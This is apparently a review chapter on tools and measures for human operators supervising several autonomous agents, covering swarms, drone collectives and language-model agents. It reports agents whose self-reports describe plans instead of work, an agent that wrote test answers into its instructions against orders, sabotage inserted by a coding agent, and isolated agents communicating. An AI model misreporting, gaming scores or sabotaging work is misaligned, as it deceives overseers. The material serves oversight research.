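The researchers tested four methods on an agent that moves bikes between five simulated stations. Each method takes the agent's policy and a situation described by 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and produces an alternative situation. One method looks for a different past that would have changed the decision, and another looks for a future in which the decision would change. An operator could use the future-based method to anticipate when an agent will switch actions.

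All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of 100 selected situations. After many hours of training, one method produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond, but 18% of its counterfactuals were impossible situations, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The other three produced only possible situations, but took an average of 35 to 191 seconds for each. Even the simplest counterfactuals changed about 12 of the 38 features (31%), which is a lot for a supervisor to compare while other agents need attention.

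Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with users, which they name as a limitation. Before a mission, a designer using the slower methods could prepare explanations for the decisions operators question most, then prepare them again after an update.

Few systems can yet explain themselves without such preparation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a 2026 review, examined 105 studies and found 24 whose systems explain their behaviour during use, or are meant to. It grades these systems from level 0 (no explanation) to level 5 (explanations of all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour for every relevant audience). No working system got past level 2, where a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Five reached that level, eight reached level 1, and the other 11 were mainly concepts.

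The review found no accepted standard for evaluating these explanations. Many researchers used computed measures because studies with people take time, money and organisation. It also found no work on the robustness of self-explanations, including whether small changes in a situation produce very different explanations. Operators would need explanations to be stable in this way to learn from them. EARL and the review offer methods to try, but almost no evidence about how operators perform with them.

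## Support intervention in groups that decide collectively

In a large group that decides collectively, members follow simple rules about their neighbours, and the group's choice emerges from many small exchanges between them. There may be no single robot the operator can move to fix a problem, as there is when one of two search robots relays the other's radio signal. The operator needs to see how the group's choice is developing and when a command would help, because in some groups a command that comes too early does harm.

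### Why watching each member is not enough

A robot swarm is a group whose members coordinate through local rules instead of a central plan. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of animal groups in which each member moves away from very close neighbours, aligns with those slightly farther away and moves towards more distant ones. The same rules can produce a rotating ring or a group travelling in one direction, depending on the distances in the rules and how the group starts. In either case, a display of one member would show it following its rules correctly.

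A group can also choose badly when every member works as designed, so checking each member for faults won't reveal the problem. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020) simulated collectives of 200 drones that pick a site much as honeybees pick a new hive. Drones fly out from a hub, assess a site and return to recruit others, and they recruit more strongly for better sites. But drones that visit a nearby site get back sooner, so that site gains supporters faster. When the best site was farther away than poorer ones, the collectives chose it only 6.8% of the time.

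An aid therefore has to track the exchanges between agents as well as the agents themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating, which is another reason to monitor the links between agents.

### How effort grows with the group

The operator's effort depends on how the agents work together as well as how many there are. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish three cases:

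| What the operator commands | Example | Effort if the number of robots doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The group as one | Drawing a region on a map for all the robots to search | Stays the same |
| Each robot separately | Checking the victims that each robot reports | Doubles |
| Robots that depend on one another | Steering robots that push a box together | More than doubles |

Box pushing takes so much effort because each action creates more work. When one robot pushes a corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move another robot to straighten it and then go back to the first. If every pair of robots needed one such adjustment a minute, four robots would need 6 adjustments a minute and eight would need 28. Fan-out estimates apply only to robots that the operator can help separately. Sycara and Lewis expected control of the kind box pushing requires to be extremely difficult even with a few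 robots, so a designer should automate the coordination where possible.

Commanding the group as one also limits the operator, who has few ways to change a swarm's behaviours because designers fix them in advance. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists the usual options: broadcasting a command to every robot, selecting a subgroup, adjusting a parameter or steering a few leaders.

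Selecting subgroups can be worth the extra effort in cluttered surroundings. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people guided a simulated robot swarm that collected information. An algorithm written for the task did better than people in open areas, but people who selected groups of robots and gave them new instructions did better than the algorithm in areas with many obstacles and walls.

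But Kolling and colleagues point out that the effort of supervision grows with the number of subgroups, and faster than that if the subgroups interfere with each other. To estimate workload, a designer should count the groups that need separate decisions. For example, an operator with 800 drones in four independent collectives has four groups to supervise.

### Helping four collectives choose sites

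Cody, Roundtree and Adams tested this arrangement. Each operator supervised four collectives of 200 drones over a simulated area of about two square kilometres. Each collective had to find the best site within 500 metres of its hub, move there and then choose again. Operators could ask a collective to investigate a site, which gave the site 10 more supporters. They could also tell the collective to abandon a site, or to choose one immediately if at least 30% of its drones already supported it.

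Twenty-eight people used three sets of decision rules. The original rules favoured nearby sites. The corrected rules made drones wait before recruiting for a nearby site and recruit more often for a distant one. With the third set, the drones explored but could not agree by themselves, so the operator had to build support and make the decision.

| | Original rules | Corrected rules | Operator decides |
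|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an operator | 52% | 75% | – |
| Correct with an operator | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Correct with an operator, best site far away | 56% | 81% | 88% |
| Time per decision with an operator | 3.0 min | 4.0 min | 5.3 min |
| Interventions per 12 decisions | 4.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Questions about what would happen next answered correctly | 79% | 90% | 77% |

An intervention here means telling a collective to abandon a site that at least 10% of its drones supported.

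Operators helped most when the collectives used the worst-performing rules. With the original rules, operators raised accuracy on distant sites from 6.8% to 56%, mainly by slowing the collectives down and pushing them towards better choices. But collectives using the corrected rules reached 64% on those decisions without an operator. If operators repeatedly overrule a group for the same reason, designers should therefore try to fix its rules before building a better aid.

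Leaving the decision to the operator was not significantly more accurate than using the corrected rules. It also took over a minute longer and required about twice as many requests per minute. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the three versions, but people reported less mental demand and time pressure when no decision could be made without them. They always used this version last, after practising with the other two, so Cody and colleagues suspect that experience explains part of the difference.

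### Showing the members or the whole

Those operators used a display that showed each collective as a single icon. The icon had four sections, for drones that were undecided, in favour of a site, committed to it or moving there, and each section grew brighter as the number of drones in that state rose. Each site's icon showed the site's value and level of support. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared this display with a more traditional one that showed all 800 drones as coloured dots. Both displays had windows that people could open for exact numbers.

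Each display had 28 users in the analysis. These are the results with the corrected rules:

| | Every drone | Each collective as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| – what is happening | 59% | 92% |
| – what it means | 72% | 88% |
| – what will happen next | 65% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
| Overall workload | 62 | 57 |
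| Mental demand | 19 | 24 |

All the differences except the one in overall workload were statistically significant. With the group display, people understood the situation much better and made better decisions, with a small gain in speed. They also had to think harder, perhaps because they could no longer watch the drones stream towards a site and had to work out from the icons what a collective was doing.

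Operators using the display that showed every drone barely improved accuracy. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the same collectives in simulations without an operator. Roundtree and colleagues report this as a significant improvement, but their test compared single decisions, each either right or wrong, with averages from repeated simulations. Such a comparison can produce a significant difference even when the overall rates are nearly equal.

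Another weakness is that the comparison between displays combined two studies at different universities, so the researchers did not assign people to displays at random. Half the people who used the group display had already completed a session with the original rules, while everyone who used the other display began with the corrected ones. This extra practice could explain some of the group display's advantage, though probably not a 25-point gap in awareness.

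The icons did not make everything clear, and people with the group display opened so many windows that their screens were slightly more cluttered than those showing every drone. They also told collectives to abandon the best site somewhat more often, but this difference was not significant. Roundtree and colleagues suggest putting the main fact on the icon, such as "F8" for a collective that favours site 8.

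Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, then compared both displays under two of the sets of rules and found that no combination was best at everything. With the display of every drone, people correctly answered 80% of questions about what was happening when they made the decisions, and 59% when the collectives did. With the group display, their predictions of what would happen next were less accurate when they made the decisions (77%) than when the collectives did (90%). Doing more of the work may help operators follow what is happening but leave them less attention for what comes next.

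Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kolling and colleagues describe a search experiment in which people did about as well with only the swarm's centre and average direction as with every robot's position. But the first paper by Roundtree and colleagues cites a study in which people did worse with summaries than with individual positions when steering a swarm to a place or around obstacles. A designer could start with the group display for choices between options, and keep the members visible when the group's shape matters. Individual positions may also help when a few drones get lost. In these experiments, lost drones sometimes kept exploring a site the collective had abandoned, which could make the command look as if it had failed.

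### When waiting makes the result better

Some groups need time to settle after a command, so they do better for a while if the operator leaves them alone, whereas other agents get worse. Researchers call this benefit neglect benevolence.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots in search of targets. Each time the operator sent a new direction, each robot misread it by a random amount, then corrected itself by repeatedly averaging its direction with those of its neighbours. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

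Each person worked with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Direction commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| How well connected the swarm was | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

People sent fewer commands when they had to wait for the result, and their swarms held together better. But they found the most targets with no delay, so the experiment does not show that waiting improved the search overall. Kolling and colleagues later summarised it as evidence that frequent commands lowered performance, a stronger claim than these figures support. Walker and colleagues found that two strategies worked about equally well. Some people let the robots agree on a direction. Others often pulled the robots together,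 which covered more ground but made the swarm's course less accurate.

The theoretical case for waiting is stronger. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) prove in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that waiting can be the best choice for a class of simple mathematical systems, and they show how to calculate the best moment to act.

The following example has two moments of intervention and uses invented numbers. Suppose robots normally travel 2 metres apart and lose contact when they are more than 4 metres apart. After each turn, they drift 1.5 metres farther apart in the first 10 seconds, then close up again, taking 40 seconds in all to settle. If the swarm splits, it needs 60 seconds to rejoin before it can settle. The operator has just sent one turn and now wants another.

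| Second turn sent | Widest gap | What happens | Settled on the new course |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 m | The swarm splits | 10 + 60 + 40 = 110 s |
| After 40 seconds | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 m | The swarm stays together | 40 + 40 = 80 s |

By waiting 30 seconds, the operator gets the swarm onto its new course 30 seconds sooner. If an early turn only sometimes splits the swarm, waiting saves time when

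chance of a split × time to recover > extra time spent waiting

If the chance is 40%, acting early adds an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds of recovery, which is less than the 30 seconds of waiting, so the operator should turn the swarm at once. The rule is based only on time, so the operator should also act at once if the swarm is about to fly into something.

### What the aid should show

**Progress towards agreement.** The aid should show how many members support each option, how many are undecided and how quickly these numbers are changing. Showing only the leading option could mislead the operator. If a nearby site has 50 supporters and a better but more distant one has 20, the nearby site may lead only because flights to it are shorter. Cody and colleagues suggest drawing arrows from the hub to the sites that drones favour, which could reveal a preference for nearby sites. For a moving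 swarm, the aid could show how closely the robots agree on a direction. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to time their commands nearly as well as the calculated optimum, and that clearly displaying the quantities the robots are agreeing on can improve performance.

**Time left before commitment.** In the site experiments, a collective committed to a site when 60 drones favoured it and moved when 100 did. Suppose support rises from 40 to 50 drones in 30 seconds. Because new supporters also recruit, support may keep growing by a quarter every 30 seconds and reach 60 in about 25 seconds, rather than the 30 it would take at a steady rate. An operator who needs 20 seconds to choose and send a command would have only about 5 seconds to spare. The group display outlined a site in blue once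 support passed 30%, when the collective was already about to commit, so an earlier warning would give operators more time to object.

The countdown should end at the last moment a command still works. In the site experiments, operators could no longer influence a collective once they had told it to decide. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on human-swarm teams in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends partly on whether operators can contest and override what the swarm does.

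The aid could simulate the effects of acting now and of waiting, and report, for example, "Turn now: about 74 seconds, 40% chance of splitting. Wait 30 seconds: about 80 seconds, should stay together." Without a good simulation, it could use rougher signs that the group has settled. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests combining the time since the last command with how accurately the swarm follows its direction and how well it holds together.

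These forecasts have to change when the group changes. If an update replaced the original site-selection rules with the corrected ones, an unassisted decision would take 4.8 minutes on average instead of 2.5. An operator used to the old version could mistake normal deliberation for a deadlock and step in too early. The designer should measure settling times again after each update and include them in the change report.

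A group that has learned its own rules may have no written threshold for commitment, but the designer can estimate one from recorded runs in which no one intervened. If the option that first reached 35% support went on to win in 95 of 100 runs, the aid should treat 35% as the point of commitment and warn the operator well before any option reaches it.

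## Design tools for supervising language-model agents

Agents built on language models produce text, code and actions on websites, and often a person can check this work only by reading it. But one agent can write six to nine times as fast as a person can read. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), while an average adult reads about 5. The paper also cites an estimate from the AI company Anthropic that a single request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which would take more than 13 minutes to read. An operator with three or four agents therefore has to choose what to check.

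Many developers rely on an agent's own report of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Any report must omit some details, but reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed correction. Operators most need an accurate account when an agent departs from its plan, but the further the work departed, the more the report tended to describe the plan instead of the work.

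The operator's idea of a correct result can also change during the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. Some added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they had asked for. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". A tool that checks the result only against the original request would misjudge some of this work.

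### How developers supervise several coding agents

The researchers behind *ParallelPilot* interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Three agents was the most common number. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring them took real effort, and they had developed five practices for managing it:

| Practice | What developers did | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divided the work into tasks, wrote down requirements and picked one task to watch closely | Not knowing where to look first |
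| Isolating | Kept agents away from each other's files (11 of 14 split up the code or tasks to do this) | Reconciling conflicting changes, which for one developer took longer than doing the tasks in turn |
| Logging | Kept text files of decisions and results | Forgetting what they had asked an agent to do |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that a glance could reach every agent | Missing updates while looking elsewhere |
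| Triaging | Watched for finished work, questions, errors and unexpected delays | Finding that an agent had been waiting for an answer |

The researchers then built a tool to support these practices. Before work starts, it points out tasks that would change the same file or that depend on each other's results. While the agents run, it keeps a full log, a medium-length history and a one-line summary for each agent. A dashboard shows every agent as a card, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time.

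Sixteen developers tested the tool by working on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one with their usual kind of coding assistant. Each project had six tickets, each a short description of a change to make. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
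| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last two. The tool may have helped more than the throughput figures show. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with it, so they could not have done more. Six of the eight who used it first also said they carried planning habits from it into the session without it.

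But the developers did not have to review the code. Suppose each ticket also needed five minutes of careful review, which the tool did not speed up. The time per ticket would rise from about 3.7 to 8.7 minutes at the slower rate and from 2.2 to 7.2 at the faster one, so the gain in throughput would shrink from 63% to about 20%. A designer should therefore measure how many results people accept after checking them, as well as how many the agents finish.

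A plausible explanation for the control results is that a blinking card shows the operator which agent has stopped, but not whether its approach is right or how to correct it. Asked which arrangement made output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. Some said that tracking the agents by hand had kept them familiar with the work, and one described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem in older kinds of automation. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in control.

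Familiarity matters because reviewing code is hard even for someone looking for problems. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

### Finding errors in a long record

Grunde-McLaughlin and her team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to find a better way of showing what an agent did. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse websites, run code and save files. Its interface shows screenshots of the browser beside a trace, which is a running record of the agent's plan, actions and summaries.

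In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. The hardest was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In a simpler task, one person read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

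The trace contained a great deal of information, but people found it wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the details only if something seemed wrong. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
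- The specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, with ticks for the requirements the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions.

The 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
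| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People were worst at catching errors with the flowchart because a sensible sequence of steps made them trust the result. An agent can visit the right website, look for the right page and still read the wrong price. The citation display sometimps showed the steps in a different order from the one the agent had followed, so people struggled to see whether an early mistake had made all the later steps wrong. The display also took people through the agent's steps without showing what the agent had failed to find.

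The specification showed missing information, and people liked seeing the assumptions, but they found it disconnected from the process. They returned to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, which may help explain why the specification took longer.

The comparison is rough because each display was used with different tasks. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements, 9 of 23 correct compared with 15 of 23.

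For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the trace in one interface. Clicking a requirement or assumption took participants to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

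| | Old trace | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, although the interval includes zero. Their overall accuracy improved only slightly. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from two correct answers that they rejected with the old trace but accepted with the new interface.

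The higher confidence is a more serious concern, because an operator who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it again. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, people saw a tick. An automatically generated checklist could add its own mistakes. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Operators supervising several agents would rarely have time to do that.

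### Lookup, short waits and conflicts between agents

Three other tools support different parts of the operator's work. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for following several long-running agents. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a second chat window that people can use while an agent works. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display of the goals that a group of agents is working towards.

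| Tool | Test with people | Main results | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 people looked up facts in finished runs | 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and 93% correct instead of 80% | Steering agents while they run |
| Sidecar | 16 people made videos or small web tools with one agent | Time on other browser tabs during waits fell from 35% to 13%, but mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7 | Quality of the finished work, and supervising several agents |
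| OrchVis | None | None | Whether people notice and resolve conflicts better with it |

AgentGUI shows the same run in several ways, including a feed of actions, a timeline and a view of the commands. In a test, people answered questions faster with AgentGUI than with an existing dashboard that held the same kinds of information, probably because of how AgentGUI arranged it. They also answered more accurately, but part of that difference came from one person who got only half the questions right with the existing dashboard. The questions told people what to look for, so the test did not measure whether they would notice a problem without being prompted, as an operator must.

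AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, which divides a task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has met each one, and sends the agent back to work if any are unmet. Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on four small language models without any human operators. One audit raised the average share of a task completed from 44% to 78% for one model, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. But the scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so these figures are weak evidence that the work was correct.

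Sidecar is a tool for people to use while they wait a minute or two for an agent. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day and found that watching an agent felt like wasted time, but switching to something else broke people's concentration. Sidecar reads the agent's work as it happens. It lists decisions that the user's request left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas to explore. It can't change the agent's work, so people can think aloud in it without triggering an unwanted edit.

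Six of the 16 people in the test discovered decisions they didn't want while the agent was still running. Others realised how much their instructions had left out. But suggestions that looked too far ahead or arrived too quickly were tiring. One person was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but each new suggestion made them start again. Designers should probably show only a few decisions at a time, and only ones about the work in progress.

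It's less clear that an operator with several agents should stay with one of them. Time away from an agent counts as a distraction in this experiment, but the operator could use it to help another agent that needs it. A designer could collect the open decisions from all the agents in one list, put those where a mistake would do the most harm first, and let the operator go through the list while waiting. Pu and colleagues suggest a version of Sidecar that covers several agents, but have not tested one.

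OrchVis is the only one of the three designed mainly for conflicts between agents. The user first sets goals with the system, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary for a trip. The system then assigns the work to different agents and checks each goal as they proceed. If the flight agent's choice clashes with an evening show that another agent has planned, the system marks both goals on the display, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected work.

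Zhou proposes a score for how well the agents have met a goal:

score = hard requirements met / all hard requirements + weight × soft requirements met / all soft requirements

OrchVis scores a plan by adding the fraction of hard requirements (essentials) it meets to a weighted fraction of the soft ones (preferences). This score alone could mislead an operator. If preferences have a weight of 0.5, a plan that meets three of four hard requirements and every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets every hard requirement but no preferences scores only 1. OrchVis also reports whether the agents have achieved the goal, and a designer should show that result first.

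### Can another model read the record?

If people can't read everything, a second language model could search the record for decisions they should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role, using three kinds of problem:

- The researchers removed important conditions from a task description, and the model had to find the matching behaviour in the code.
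- They changed what the code did in ways that the existing tests would not detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches might now accept similar answers.
- They took records of real coding sessions and cut them off just before the user objected to something. The model had to find the decision that caused the objection.

The researchers also tried organising the evidence before the model read it. For a coding session, their method groups each request with the actions and response that followed, and keeps a link to every original passage. This helped the models find decisions and evidence in most cases, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for the real sessions.

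A checking model can also accept unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. They found 63 claims that the log did not support, and the model had accepted 37 of them. They therefore drew no conclusions from its decisions.

A monitor can save the operator time by pointing to passages worth reading. But an operator who treats everything it leaves out as safe will overlook the problems it misses, as with an alarm that fails to sound. The tool should not label work "verified" if only another model has checked it.

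### From a finished run to an accepted result

**State the requirements and assumptions.** The tool can draft a list of requirements before the agents start, have the operator correct it, and add assumptions as the agents make them. For the aquarium task, the list might look like this:

| Item | Status | Evidence to open |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an annual pass for the family | Found | The aquarium's membership page |
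| Daily price for a five-year-old | Not found, so the agent estimated it | The failed search and the estimate |
| The family lives outside Washington state | Assumed | The residency box the agent left empty |
| All four visits cost the same | Assumed | The calendar, where prices vary by day |

The last three lines deserve attention first because any of them could change the answer. An operator who lives in Washington could correct the third line, and the tool should then identify the later steps that depended on it. If the operator changes a requirement partway through, the tool should also reopen any results it checked against the old one. Some participants in the first trace study asked to see what had changed when an agent revised its plan.

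**Every summary should link to its evidence.** Where possible, that evidence should be the log or the result itself, because the agent's statement that it did something is the claim the operator needs to check. In the shopping-cart example, a link to the cart would have shown the operator the mistake that the agent's description repeated. Five short claims with one link each are also more useful than a paragraph that cites five screenshots, since some participants didn't open every screenshot when a claim had several.

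A supervision tool should show actions that are hard to undo, even if the agent's summary leaves them out. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions appeared to be of this kind, such as commands to delete whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, so an operator could review all of them without much extra work.

**Tools should separate "finished" from "accepted".** An agent can report that it has finished, but only the operator, or a check the operator has chosen to rely on, should mark the work as accepted. In the *ParallelPilot* dashboard, an agent's card turns green when the agent reports completion, but the task moves to the "Done" column only after the developer confirms it.

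One run in the AgentGUI study shows why a good score is not enough reason to accept an agent's work. The agent had to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It wrote the answers to its practice questions into the instructions, which it had been told not to do, and scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on new ones. A dashboard that reported only the practice score would have made this run look perfect.

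Tests have similar limits. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests do not always make checking easier, and recommends evidence that people can take in quickly, such as a preview of the finished page. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that some faults did not show up when people ran the code, and only those who had set aside time to read it caught them. The paper suggests highlighting the changes most likely to fail silently. Operators could then spend more time on a change to price calculations than on a new button colour.

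The tool should also keep the number of results waiting for acceptance visible. If agents finish 15 results an hour and the operator can review 12, the backlog grows by three an hour. The tool could then hold back new tasks until the operator catches up.

**Operators should be able to move quickly from overview to detail.** One click on an agent's card should show its unanswered questions and latest results, and a click on any of these should open the exact change, command or web page behind it. The tool should then return the operator to the same place, because finding it again takes time. It should also show the work at a level the operator can judge. A designer who tried Sidecar wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing, but Sidecar showed her decisions about an algorithm.

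The route should also lead to an intervention. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a tool that displays an agent's run as a visual record and lets the user start a new branch from any chosen step. In one example, an agent had to compare two designs for a chat application and present the results on a web page. It finished the comparison but never produced the page. The user read the errors in the record and found that the agent needed permission to save files. With that permission, its tasks could save their results directly. The example comes from an expert user study and doesn't show how often such a tool helps.

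Branching from an earlier step could let the operator fix one bad decision without repeating good work. But it can't unsend an email or restore a file that the agent deleted outside its workspace. Before the operator starts a branch, the tool should therefore list any outside effects of the steps that the branch will replace.

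## Record where operators look and what they understand

A link to the evidence helps operators only if they open it and interpret it correctly. Testers therefore have to record both what operators look at and what they understand, and no single instrument measures both.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | How it can disturb the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where on the screen the operator looks, and when | What the operator makes of it | Needs calibration, and some people find it uncomfortable |
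| Interface log | Clicks, commands and open windows | Reading that needs no click | Hardly at all |
| Questions while the task is frozen | What the operator knows at that moment | Changes between freezes | Stops the task and may hint at what matters |
| Questions while the task runs | Answers and the time they take | Whether the operator knew the answer or looked it up | Competes with the task |
| Prediction test | How well the operator can anticipate the agents | Whether the operator can do so under pressure | Not at all if it takes place outside the task |
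| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | What the operator knew | Little after a run, more during it |

### Gaze and interface logs

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking, typically 30 to 60 times a second. The tester divides the screen into areas, such as one for each robot, and calculates three measures:

- **Time to first look** runs from an event to the operator's first look at the area that shows it.
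- **Dwell time** is the total time the operator spends looking at an area.
- **Switches** are moves of the gaze from one agent's area to another's.

The tester has to decide how long a look must last to count. Suppose an operator is watching robot A when robot C stops. The operator's gaze crosses robot B for 60 milliseconds and settles on C 1.5 seconds after the stop, which is the time to first look. Zhou and colleagues require a look to last at least 100 milliseconds, so they would count one switch, from A to C. Without that minimum, they would count two, and B would seem to have received attention.

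Eye trackers also lose data. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) recorded where supervisors of delivery drones looked during hour-long sessions. When they were looking at the four displays, they spent 71% of the time on nearby air traffic and 24% on the delivery interface. But the tracker lost data when people moved their heads quickly, it overheated twice, and an experimenter once unplugged it. Testers should report how much of each session the tracker captured, because a gap in the data does not mean the operator looked away.

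If an interface shows one agent at a time, a log of open views gives a rough dwell time for each agent without an eye tracker. The log is less useful when all the agents share a screen, because the operator can check one without clicking. An open view is also weak evidence that the operator is reading it.

### Why looking is not understanding

People can miss something in plain view. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* found that both experienced and novice security camera operators failed to notice unexpected events on their screens. They were less likely to miss events relevant to what they were monitoring. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six forms of this failure in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* and illustrate them with everyday cases such as overlooking a motorcycle at a junction.

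People can also see a problem and still not solve it. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 novices managing simulated air traffic. They examined two planned conflicts, an easy one between two aircraft and a difficult one among three.

| | Easy, solved | Easy, unsolved | Difficult, solved | Difficult, unsolved |
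|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the aircraft involved | 36 s | 16 s | 69 s | 82 s |
| Commands to those aircraft | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

In the easy conflict, people who failed had looked at the aircraft less than half as long as people who succeeded, so they had probably not noticed the problem. In the difficult conflict, people who failed looked at least as long as those who succeeded but gave fewer commands. Navia and colleagues conclude that these people had detected the conflict but could not plan how to resolve it. An alarm might help when operators miss a conflict, but those who see it and can't resolve it need a recommendation. The researchers could not have distinguished the two kinds of failure from dwell time alone, and even with the command log, they had to infer when people noticed each conflict.

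Long looks have yet another possible meaning. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes researchers who treat frequent looks at an automated system as a sign of low trust. An operator who keeps looking at one robot may be interested in it, confused by it or suspicious of it. Each gaze measure therefore needs a check of what the operator understood:

| Gaze measure | A misleading result | Check to pair with it |
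|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | The operator looks at once but does not see that the robot is stuck | "What is wrong with robot C?" |
| Dwell time | The operator looks for a long time because the display is confusing | "What will robot C do next, and does it need you?" |
| Switches | The operator looks at every robot but remembers little | "What was robot A doing when you left it?" |

### Questions about the situation

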